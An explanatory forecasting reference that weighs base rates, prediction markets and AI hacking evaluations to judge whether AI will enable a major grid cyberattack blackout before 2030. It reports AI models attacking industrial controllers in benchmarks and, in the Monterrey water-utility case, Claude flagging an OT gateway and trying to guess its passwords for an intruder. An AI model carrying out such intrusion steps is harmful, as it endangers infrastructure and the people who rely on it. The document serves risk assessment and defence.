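# Will AI Enable a Major Cyberattack Blackout of a Power Grid Before 2030?

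## What would count as an AI-enabled blackout, and what forecasters have said

Computers control much of the equipment in a power grid. Attackers who take over those computers can cut the power, as hackers linked to Russia did in Ukraine in 2015. AI has since become good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which raises the question of whether someone will use it to cause a far larger blackout before 2030.

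Specialists disagree about the risk of a major cyberattack. In *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, Skinner (2026) quoted Emerson Brooking, an expert on international security policy, who thinks a "cyber 9/11" is a lot closer than it was a few years ago because AI tools let more people find and exploit weaknesses, potentially at hundreds of targets at once. In *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported that all of the more than 50 leaders they talked to in government, AI, business and security expected constant, highly disruptive attacks on companies and infrastructure over the next 18 months. Knake, however, judged in *Cyberattack on the US power grid* that disrupting the grid would be "extremely difficult but not impossible", requiring months of planning, a lot of money and a team with broad expertise.

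Brooking mostly discusses how attackers get in. Knake, writing well before today's AI models, was concerned with everything else an attacker has to do, and the main disagreement is over how much of that work AI can now take on.

Some of the disagreement is just about definitions. "Blackout" can mean a town without power for an hour or a third of the United States without power for a week, and "AI-enabled" can mean as little as a hacker using a chatbot to polish an email.

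### How a grid runs, and why an office break-in does not cut power

Generation is the part of a grid that makes electricity, such as power stations, wind farms and solar parks. Transmission lines carry the electricity over long distances at high voltage, and distribution lines deliver it to customers at lower voltage. Control room staff monitor the grid on screens, match supply to demand second by second, keep the voltage within limits, and open or close switches remotely when something goes wrong.

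No single control room runs the whole US grid. *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the country has over 7,300 power plants and three separate interconnections, each with thousands of utilities. It describes this fragmentation as a weakness because it hinders a uniform approach to security. The fragmentation also makes a very large blackout harder to cause, since one break-in usually reaches only one company.

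The computers that do the switching are part of operational technology (OT). The US standards agency NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* defines OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do. Its core is industrial control systems, which include programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and switch equipment such as pumps and valves. Office IT, by contrast, handles work such as email, billing and payroll. The first concern in OT is typically availability rather than confidentiality, according to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), a university summary of the NIST guidance. A utility therefore can't switch off its control equipment for an update whenever somebody finds a flaw.

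An intruder in a utility's office network can read email or lock up billing records without interrupting the power supply. To cut power, the intruder normally has to get from there into the operational technology (OT) network and work out which device controls what. The intruder then has to cause a change that automatic protection does not block and staff cannot quickly reverse. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes human operators as a non-digital barrier between attackers and physical effects, and as a source of resilience during and after an attack. Chinese state hackers have for several years been prepositioning in US infrastructure, which means gaining and keeping hidden access so that they can disrupt it later. CSIS notes that these intrusions have not caused outages.

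A cyberattack could also cause a blackout indirectly, if a grid operator shut down its own equipment in response. In 2021, criminals attacked the IT systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, which then shut its pipeline for five days to contain the attack. The shutdown affected about 45% of the East Coast's fuel supply. However, even a successful attack on a power station may not disrupt the wider grid. A British plant went down for four days after a reported cyberattack in July 2026, with no effect on the wider supply, according to TrendAI's *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown*.

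### Cascading blackouts

Operators generally plan for the sudden loss of a large plant or line. Very large blackouts tend to happen when losses follow one another faster than anyone can respond. In a cascading blackout, one failure overloads neighbouring equipment or pushes its voltage out of range, automatic protection disconnects that equipment to prevent damage, and the disconnection puts more strain on the equipment still running. An attacker who started a cascade would not have to cut off each customer individually.

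The best recent example of a cascading blackout is the complete loss of power in continental Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, which did not involve hackers. The Government of Spain (2025) traced the trouble to the previous evening. The grid operator had scheduled ten thermal power stations to help control voltage the next day, but one became unavailable and the operator did not replace it for the middle of the day. Just after noon, power on the network began to swing unusually. Operators calmed the swings with their standard measures, but these also raised the voltage. From 12:32 the voltage climbed fast, and installations in Granada, Badajoz, Seville and elsewhere disconnected, some apparently when they should not have. Each disconnection triggered the next, the connection to the rest of Europe through France failed, and the system collapsed. The whole cascade lasted about 90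 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

Many people, including senior officials, at first suspected that a cyberattack had caused the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 (Feingold and Beato, *Iberian blackout*, 2025). More than 75 people worked on the Spanish government's cybersecurity investigation, which covered the grid operator, the control centres and the power plants. They found security gaps but no evidence of an attack. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, which summarises the findings of a 49-member European expert panel, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including poor voltage control and generators disconnecting one after another. A judge opened a cyberterrorism inquiry the day after the blackout and closed it in January 2026 (Orain, *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case*, 2026).

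Prediction markets, where people bet on events, also pointed away from a cyberattack. Struct's *Spain power outage caused by hack* (2025) records $260,000 of trading on Polymarket over whether a hack was to blame, with late trades putting the probability at about 0.1%. The market allowed only a week for anyone to discover a hack, so the low price is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. In Manifold's *What caused the Spanish power blackout?* (2025), "Cyberattack" resolved No in June.

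The Iberian blackout is reassuring in some ways and worrying in others. The collapse depended on the grid already being in poor shape that day, and an outsider would find it hard to create those conditions or time an attack to match them. Power also came back fairly quickly. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the last of nearly 60 million people had power again after around 17 hours.

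### Three sizes of blackout

A forecast has to fix both how many people lose power and for how long. The thresholds below are this reference's own.

| Size | People without power | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Any public outage from a cyberattack that falls short of a major one | Any |
| Major | At least one million | At least a day |
| Catastrophic | About 100 million | About a week |

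The Iberian blackout is at the top of the European grid operators' severity scale, but a cyberattack with the same effects would count as small here because power returned within a day. This is awkward, but the one-day threshold is worth keeping because damage from cyberattacks is often reversible (Johansmeyer 2025). An outage that lasts longer than a day suggests that the attackers broke something or kept operators from restoring supply. Without the threshold, a brief disturbance would also qualify, like the one in Britain in August 2019 that cut off over a million customers for nearly an hour.

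The one-million figure is close to one that risk modellers already use. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which a leading state-level hacking organisation attacks a large part of the US grid and about one million customers lose power. (A customer is usually a household or a business, so the number of people would be higher.)

The size of a catastrophic blackout comes from GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which puts it four orders of magnitude above any grid cyberattack on record. If disruption means the number of people affected multiplied by the length of the outage, the smallest major blackout would be roughly ten times as disruptive as the largest grid cyberattack so far.

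### What "AI-enabled" means

On the loosest reading, an attack is AI-enabled if the attackers used AI at all. This definition will soon cover nearly every attack. By October 2025, half of the respondents at critical infrastructure organisations in one survey said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year, according to the background to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). If most hackers use AI the way many office workers do, knowing that a blackout was AI-enabled in this sense would not show whether AI raised the risk.

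A much stricter reading requires AI to have carried out most of the attack. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a spying campaign had reached that level, with a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to carry out around 80–90% of it. But a state with many skilled hackers might have managed the same campaign without AI. The strict reading also excludes attacks in which AI does only a small part, even if the attackers could not have done that part themselves, such as when a group with no power engineer relies on a model to make sense of an unfamiliar control system.

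This reference uses a third reading, under which an attack counts if, without AI, it would probably have failed or nobody would have tried it. Of the three, only this one bears on whether AI makes a blackout more likely. Its drawback is that nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. Investigators may well find traces of AI in an attack, but showing that the attackers would have failed without it is much harder, and after a real blackout the answer would probably remain a matter of judgement.

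### What the published forecasts measured

The closest thing to a direct forecast is the RAND question on whether an AI-enabled attack, attributed to a state, would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The final crowd forecast from 67 forecasters was 4%, and the question resolved No.

The rules were loose in most respects. An attack counted as AI-enabled if it used AI-written phishing emails or if credible reporting described it with a phrase like "AI-assisted". A two-hour service outage or a loss of more than $1 million could count as significant disruption, and the infrastructure could be a hospital or a food company instead of a grid. But the rules excluded attacks by criminal groups without ties to a state, as well as purely defensive shutdowns. Only 19 named countries qualified, and Poland and Ukraine were not among them.

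The 4% can't be reliably adjusted to estimate the chance of a bigger blackout over a longer period. It was the last forecast before the question closed, when almost no time was left for an attack, so it mostly reflects the lack of a qualifying attack up to then. The resolution is more informative. No attack met even this low bar in about six months, which is mildly reassuring about attacks by states but is very little evidence about a rare, much larger event over three years.

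Three older questions on Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast events, cover similar themes, and all three resolved No. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters ended at 0.5%. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) covered any major attack before 2025 in which large language models played an important part, and its 132 forecasters ended at 0.4%. Metaculus' *Will an attack on the electrical grid cause an extended power outage* concerned a major US city, and its title does not limit it to cyberattacks. Its 50 forecasters gave a median of 5%. These forecasts are mainly of historical interest, since the two AI questions closed at the end of 2024, before the models that now worry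 specialists came out.

Another Metaculus question is about whether a cyberattack "targeting AI systems" will cause a significant power blackout in the United States before 2028. The listings beside the older Metaculus questions showed it at 9% to 11% in October 2025. Denaburg, of the American Public Power Association, distinguishes AI as a target from AI as a tool for attackers. Utilities are starting to use AI for forecasting and for monitoring equipment, and an attacker could feed such a system corrupted data so that it suppresses alerts. A blackout that began that way would fit the Metaculus wording even if the attackers used no AI themselves. Read literally, the wording excludes a blackout in which AI agents (models that use tools and take many steps with little human direction) broke into ordinary control equipment. Some forecasters may have read it more loosely, but the 9% to 11% is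 still not an estimate of the risk at issue here, and it is now more than a year old.

Sources other than the forecasting sites give much higher probabilities, but for more vaguely defined events. VandeHei and Allen reported that Bridgewater, a very large hedge fund, said in November 2026 that it was managing money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year. An attack on banks or cloud computing could destabilize the economy without affecting a grid. The security firm Centrii put the probability of a major cyberattack on battery storage within five years at 92%, according to Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026). Centrii links such an attack to cascading blackouts, but a security firm has an obvious interest in a high figure.

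Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi appear to have no live question on whether an AI-enabled cyberattack will cause a major blackout before 2030. The closest markets are only loosely related. Struct's *Will the US conduct a cyberattack on Iran by March 31* shows an expired Polymarket contract whose rules covered serious unauthorised access as well as disruption and did not require AI. Orrery's *Cuba nationwide internet/power outage by December 31?* shows another Polymarket contract at 83% in July 2026, but the contract's title does not specify a cause.

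The gap may exist partly because a bet on a blackout could give someone a financial incentive to cause one. In July 2026, critics raised that objection to flight-cancellation contracts on Kalshi, a US prediction exchange, warning that bettors might try to force an airport to shut. Kalshi put the contracts on hold, then went ahead with one on cancellations at New York's JFK airport over two days in October, according to Fortune's *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with JFK airport wager* (2026).

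## How often cyberattacks have cut power

There is no good prediction market on this question, so a forecast has to start from the base rate, or how often similar events have happened. Hackers have definitely cut public power three times since 2015, each time in Ukraine. A fourth case, in Venezuela in January 2026, is disputed. None of these outages came close to a major blackout.

### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

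On 23 December 2015, attackers switched off substations at three regional distribution companies in Ukraine within about half an hour. Around 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA based on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The US team could not examine the technical evidence, but the separate accounts supported one another. In 2021 CISA added that the US government holds Russian state hackers responsible.

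The attackers had prepared for a long time. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, concludes that weak defences would have let them stay inside the networks for six months or more. SANS and E-ISAC were more impressed by the attackers' patient study of how each company worked than by their tools or technical skill. On the day of the attack, they used the companies' own control systems to disconnect substations. They also wiped computers and disabled communications equipment to slow the recovery, and flooded one call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages.

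Staff restored power by switching to manual operation. One company's 30 disconnected substations were off for three hours, and *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a 2017 report by the industrial security firm Dragos, puts the longest outages at about six hours. The control systems took far longer to repair. Some sites had no automated control for up to a year, but the grid could still run by hand. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on the power system as low because the outage was short and affected only a very small share of Ukraine's consumers.

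In December 2016, attackers hit a single transmission substation outside Kyiv. Part of the city and a surrounding area lost power just before midnight on 17 December, and power returned shortly after 01:00, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. The head of Ukrenergo, the national grid company, said engineers switched to manual control, started restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in about an hour and a quarter (IBTimes UK, *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*). The outage amounted to 200 megawatts, about a fifth of Kyiv's night-time use. Dragos did not specify how many people were affected, and a University of Plymouth blog's estimate of 100,000 to 200,000 is best treated as rough.

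Preparation may have begun as early as January 2016, weeks after the first blackout. Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an attack*, found that the attackers were established in the office network by October at the latest and reached the control network at the start of December, a little over two weeks before the outage. They had built the first software designed specifically to operate grid equipment. Slowik called its direct effects "rather unimpressive" considering what it could have done.

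Besides cutting the power, the attackers tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. The attempt failed. Dragos later argued that the blackout was only the first step of an attack on this protection, which could have led to physical destruction. The attempt on the relays is probably the most worrying detail of the Ukrainian attacks, because large high-voltage equipment can take months to replace.

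Dragos thought in 2017 that attackers could use the same software at several sites at once and adapt it for grids in other countries. It expected outages to last hours or perhaps a few days, but not weeks. An outage of a few days could count as a major blackout, but not a catastrophic one.

The next known version of the software appeared in April 2022, again in Ukraine, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a case study from Idaho National Laboratory, describes an attempt to cause a blackout through a regional energy provider, which defenders stopped. Ukraine's computer emergency team and the Slovak security firm ESET blamed Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, according to Packet Storm's *Sandworm Hackers Attempted A Third Blackout In Ukraine*. Researchers had already tied the group to the blackouts of 2015 and 2016.

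Sandworm succeeded six months later, causing an unplanned outage on 10 October 2022, probably by opening circuit breakers at substations. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) gives the account of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated. The hackers were in the victim's network by June and may have had access to its control system for up to three months. The outage coincided with the start of several days of Russian missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the victim's city. The hackers may have been ready to attack three weeks earlier, which suggests that they waited for the right moment, but Mandiant had too little evidence to conclude that the attack was coordinated with the strikes.

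Mandiant did not publish the number of customers affected or the length of the outage. Tomlinson, in *Cyber attackers shut off power in Ukraine again*, calls it short and counts it as the third confirmed outage caused by Russian hackers in Ukraine. Missiles were hitting the same city's infrastructure, so it would be hard to work out how much difference the hackers made. The outage still belongs in the count of small blackouts because Mandiant is clear that the attack cut power. The public learned of it only 13 months later, so other small blackouts may well remain undisclosed.

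Over these seven years the attacks seem to have become quicker to build without becoming bigger. Mandiant estimates that Sandworm may have developed the part of the October 2022 attack aimed at control equipment in as little as two months. In 2022 Sandworm also left out many of the extra disruptive steps it had used in 2015 and 2016, which Mandiant attributes partly to the faster pace of wartime operations. As far as anyone has reported, Sandworm, one of the world's most experienced groups of grid hackers, never cut off more customers than it did on its first attempt.

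### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms and two combined heat and power plants in Poland, but no customers lost power. The *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national cyber response team, calls this the first attack on the country's energy sector with a purely destructive aim.

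The wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that run the distribution network but kept generating, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The attackers' access might have let them stop generation too, but losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. Hitting many small generators at once is an obvious way to try to scale up an attack, but destabilising the grid would have taken far more than 30.

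The larger of the two heat plants supplies nearly half a million customers. Someone had been exploring its network since at least spring 2025, with particular interest in the industrial control systems. CERT Polska could not confirm that this was the same group that attacked in December. When the December attackers tried to destroy data across the plant's computers, security software blocked the attempt.

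The attackers got further at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that they studied the plant's network from 18 to 25 December, then shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system around 7:00 on the 29th. Staff began the recovery about half an hour later, while the attackers were still inside the network. The staff reset the affected controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

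Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, so its owner at first assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other incidents that day. The case is another reason to think that the public record of attacks on grids is incomplete.

Officials and security firms agree that Russia was probably behind the attacks but disagree about which hackers carried them out. In the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026), Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed groups "directly linked to the Russian services". CERT Polska traced the attackers' infrastructure to a group called Static Tundra but could not determine whether Sandworm took part. *CERT Polska Report*, a summary by the security company Rescana, links Static Tundra to the FSB, Russia's domestic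 security service, and notes that Dragos and ESET suspect Sandworm. If CERT Polska is right, this was the first destructive operation publicly attributed to Static Tundra, and Russia now has at least two groups willing to sabotage energy companies.

### Caracas, January 2026

Parts of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026 while US forces were capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said the city's lights were "largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command was among the organisations whose "effects" helped clear a path for the operation. Unnamed officials told the *New York Times* that US hackers cut the power and were able to restore it within minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*.

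The evidence of physical damage is much easier to check. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of at least three damaged substations, with bullet holes, wrecked equipment and, at one site, fires still burning. The grid and military experts CyberScoop interviewed thought this damage alone could explain the outages. Patrick Miller, who runs a grid security consultancy, asked why anyone planning to shoot up the substations would also need a cyberattack. Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused the outages.

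Both accounts could be true. Hackers might have cut the power briefly to blind the defenders, and aircraft might then have damaged the substations to keep it off. The length of the outages helps a little in distinguishing the two accounts. Some neighbourhoods near the base where US forces seized Maduro had no power for up to 36 hours, which is what one would expect from wrecked substations and is hard to reconcile with hackers restoring power within minutes. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer and digital rights advocate, told CyberScoop that power came back within minutes in very few areas and that most affected places lost it for a couple of hours.

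The grid's poor condition makes it even harder to establish how much the hackers contributed. *Layered Ambiguity*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that years of neglect had left Venezuela's grid so unreliable that sabotage is difficult to tell apart from ordinary failure. In 2019, Maduro blamed a US cyberattack for a blackout that hit at least 18 Venezuelan states, but most experts attributed it to decaying infrastructure and a fire that destroyed transmission lines. If he had been right, it would have been the first major blackout caused by a cyberattack.

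US hackers quite plausibly cut power to part of Caracas in 2026, but the public evidence does not settle whether they did. It therefore makes sense to calculate the base rate both with and without this case. Including it does not change the base rate for major blackouts, because even by the officials' account most residents lost power only briefly.

### Britain, July 2026

The most recent case, the four-day shutdown of a British power plant, is the least well documented. In August 2026 the *Telegraph* blamed Iran-backed hackers. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the type of plant and the devices the hackers reached are not publicly known. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind a series of attacks on US water systems.

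The wider supply was unaffected, so the incident wasn't a blackout by any definition. But four days is much longer than any of the Ukrainian outages lasted. If the report is accurate, hackers can now keep a generator offline for days, or at least frighten its owner into keeping it off.

### The base rate

The three confirmed blackouts fell within the twelve years from 2015 to 2026, a rate of 0.25 a year. At that rate, we would expect about 0.77 blackouts in the 3.07 years between early December 2026 and the start of 2030. If blackouts happen independently of one another at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − exp(−rate × years), or 54%.

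No cyberattack in the twelve-year record has caused a major blackout. That record is too short to conclude that the chance is zero, so this estimate follows a common statistical convention and counts no events as half an event. This gives a rate of about 0.04 a year and a 12% chance of a major blackout before 2030.

| What is counted | Events, 2015 to 2026 | Rate per year | Chance of at least one before 2030 |
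| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small blackouts, without Caracas | 3 | 0.25 | 54% |
| Small blackouts, with Caracas | 4 | 0.33 | 64% |
| Major blackouts | 0, treated as 0.5 | 0.04 | 12% |

These percentages cover cyberattacks anywhere in the world, whether or not the attackers needed AI. They are also a lot shakier than they look.

The twelve-year window starts in 2015 because the first blackout happened that year, and starting the count with an event inflates the rate. A fairer starting point would be 2010, when researchers discovered Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and showed that hackers could break physical equipment. Three blackouts in the 17 years since then lower the estimated probability of a small blackout to 42%, and the same change lowers the estimate for a major one from 12% to 9%. Counting undisclosed attacks would raise the small-blackout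 estimate but hardly affect the major one, because nobody could hide a major blackout.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes a steady rate, but the blackouts cluster in wars. All three confirmed cases arose from Russia's conflict with Ukraine, which began in 2014, and researchers have linked all three to the same group of hackers. Caracas, if it counts, was part of a military raid. The chance of another small blackout is therefore probably well above 54% if a capable state is at war and wants to cut its enemy's power, and well below 54% otherwise. The attacks on Poland show that Russia will try to damage energy companies in a country it is not openly at war with, but no customers lost power in those attacks.

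Outside armed conflict, even the count of small blackouts is zero. Applying the half-event convention to that zero gives 12%, the same as for a major blackout. It would also give 12% for a catastrophic blackout, which hardly anyone would believe. When there are no events, the estimate depends only on the convention and the length of the window. Counting no events as one event instead would nearly double the estimate to 23%.

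The record makes very high rates unlikely. If cyberattacks caused a major blackout once every four years on average, there would be only about a 5% chance of going twelve years without one. That rate would imply a 54% chance of one before 2030, so the absence of major blackouts so far is just about consistent with any probability from almost zero to a little over 50%.

The details of the attacks are more informative than their number, and on balance they suggest that 12% is too high for attackers of the kind seen so far. Sandworm had months of access, a wartime motive and several attempts, yet its largest known outage affected about 225,000 customers for at most six hours. In both 2015 and 2016, staff restored power manually the same night. The main evidence against a lower estimate is that the attackers also tried to disable protective relays in 2016. They failed, but success might have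 caused a much longer outage. All three Ukrainian blackouts also happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the base rate reflects what skilled hackers managed without modern AI.

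## What AI has added to attacks on industrial equipment

Skilled hackers caused all three confirmed cyberattack blackouts, usually after months inside the victims' networks. If AI could replace most of that skill and time, many more groups could attempt an attack, and the base rate from past attacks would understate the risk. AI agents can now break into simulated company networks and, in the laboratory, use access to a single controller to cause a physical effect. But the published tests fall well short of an attack on a defended power grid, and no publicly known attack has used AI to cut power.

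### Getting through the network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its "Cooling Tower" range involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 1.4 steps, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a version of the newer Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending.

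Two later Anthropic models did not repeat this success in AISI's tests, according to Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 got past three of the range's five checkpoints in its best attempts, and Claude Mythos 5 did not complete the range either. Both models did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company networks, so skill at ordinary hacking may not fully carry over to industrial systems. Luck could also explain part of the difference, since Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. AISI drew no strong conclusion about whether Opus 5 could attack operational technology (OT) on its own.

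The newest result is more striking, but it concerns a company network. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a test network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary users would not get the same results.

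Zero Energy matters for grids because attackers often have to get through the office network first, which took at least several weeks in Ukraine in 2016. A model that could get through that network in a day would save them a lot of time, although real attackers also have to stay hidden and learn how the victim's equipment works.

AI's hacking abilities are improving quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The tasks test general hacking skills, so the trend can't be used to predict when AI will be able to attack a grid.

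### From a controller to a physical effect

An attacker who reaches the control network still has to make the equipment do something harmful. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on four commercial programmable logic controllers (PLCs), each connected in turn to four simulated processes, such as heating a liquid or filling a tank. AI agents received a network connection to the PLC, a description of the process, a harmful goal and live readings, but had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which parts of its memory controlled the process. Each attempt lasted up to an hour or 100 actions and succeeded if the agent held the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

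Five models made 240 attempts and succeeded in 75 (31%). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts (79%), with at least one success on every combination of PLC and process. The other four models succeeded in 37 of 192 attempts (19%). Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so some of the low scores may reflect safeguards as well as lack of skill.

| Furthest point reached | Attempts |
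| --- | --- |
| No valid reading from the PLC | 98 |
| Valid reading, but no change to anything that controls the process | 5 |
| Change to the process controls, but no lasting disturbance | 22 |
| Disturbance of at least 5 seconds, but not the full goal | 40 |
| Full goal held for 30 seconds | 75 |

Nearly all of the 98 early failures were on two of the four PLCs, which most of the models never worked out how to communicate with. When Zhou and colleagues used software PLCs that all communicated the same way, all 60 attempts got as far as changing the process controls. They concluded that unfamiliar equipment slows agents down but should not count as a lasting defence.

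The later failures are more relevant to grids. Once agents had changed the process controls, they achieved the goal in 25 of 34 attempts with a single tank, but in only 11 of 33 with four connected tanks, where each change has knock-on effects. A power grid has vastly more interacting parts. However, GPT-5.5 failed in only 2 of the 40 attempts in which it changed the controls. More detailed readings also helped, raising the success rate after a relevant change from 44% to 64% in a matched comparison.

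PLCBench did not test the initial break-in, damage to equipment, effects on a whole plant or any response by staff. The staff response is especially important because staff ended the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 by switching to manual control. Holding a tank at the wrong level for 30 seconds is much easier than keeping a city without power while engineers try to restore it.

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) is the test closest to a power grid. It gave five AI models 81 tasks based on digital substations, where protection and switching equipment communicates over a network. In 60 tasks, the models analysed configuration files or recorded network traffic. In the other 21, they had access to an emulated substation device and were given an objective, such as opening a circuit breaker. GPT-5.1, the best model, succeeded in 60% of these 21 tasks with ordinary tools and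 98% with tools designed for substations.

The 98% suggests that one expert could make many less skilled people more capable by building such tools for them. It does not show that an AI model can replace a substation engineer, because the purpose-built tools contain human expertise. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used a similar approach for defence, giving Claude ready-made tools and having it imitate attacks on a model water-treatment plant, according to Anthropic.

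CritBench has large gaps too. It emulated the equipment, so the models were not tested against the manufacturers' own software, and opening one breaker is weak evidence of how a grid would react. But OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.1, and they would probably do better.

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested whether ten AI models could plan an attack on industrial systems when given a goal and information about possible targets (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). Three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts, less than the 36% achieved by the best foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

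Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell why supposedly leading ones did so badly. A plan can look sound and still fail on real equipment. Frenos sells security, so it benefits from alarming results, but its simple setup may have understated what the models could do.

### What attackers have done with AI so far

Most real attacks on industrial organisations are much less sophisticated than the laboratory tests. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes the security firm Kaspersky's review of about forty attacks from the second quarter of 2026. Most used familiar methods such as phishing and ransomware, and only a handful reached machinery. Kaspersky's researchers called many attempts to interfere with industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

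An attack on the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, is probably the clearest case of AI leading an intruder towards industrial equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into nine Mexican government bodies, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. At the utility, the intruder was looking for data to steal until Claude identified a gateway to the OT network as a valuable target. The intruder told Claude to attack it, and Claude tried to guess the passwords but failed. Dragos examined the intrusion and found no evidence that the intruder saw anything beyond the gateway.

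The intruder in Monterrey might never have tried to reach the OT network without Claude, so a successful attack could have counted as AI-enabled. But decent passwords stopped the attack, and the intruder never got far enough to need to understand pumps or valves. This was also before Mythos Preview and the GPT-6 models came out. A current model might have found another way in, though it's unclear what it would have done next.

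An attack on an Israeli food producer shows why engineering knowledge matters. The intruder changed the refrigeration controls in a way that destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Help Net Security argues that sending commands to the controller was the easy part, and that the attacker succeeded by understanding refrigeration. Its account does not mention any use of AI.

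The ZionSiphon malware was a failure by comparison. Its developers aimed it at Israeli water-treatment and desalination plants, but the security firm Darktrace found that a programming error made it delete itself before it did anything. The code meant to alter the water treatment was also unfinished. Darktrace thought a working version could have done real damage, whereas Dragos dismissed the malware as hype. Today's models could probably have fixed the programming error, but completing the sabotage would have required some knowledge of how the plants worked, which is harder for AI to supply.

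In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) jointly warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that hackers were using AI to write attack scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. Energy was among the sectors the hackers targeted most, according to the warning. The agencies said AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to develop working tools of this kind.

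The scripts described in the warning rely on known weaknesses, and the PLCs most at risk are ones that owners have left exposed to the internet or poorly protected. The agencies thought the hackers were probably still exploring targets and building their capabilities, and reported no disruption. Attackers can also target equipment this exposed without AI. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has been manipulating the readings shown to staff at some US sites without exploiting any software flaw, according to Help Net Security.

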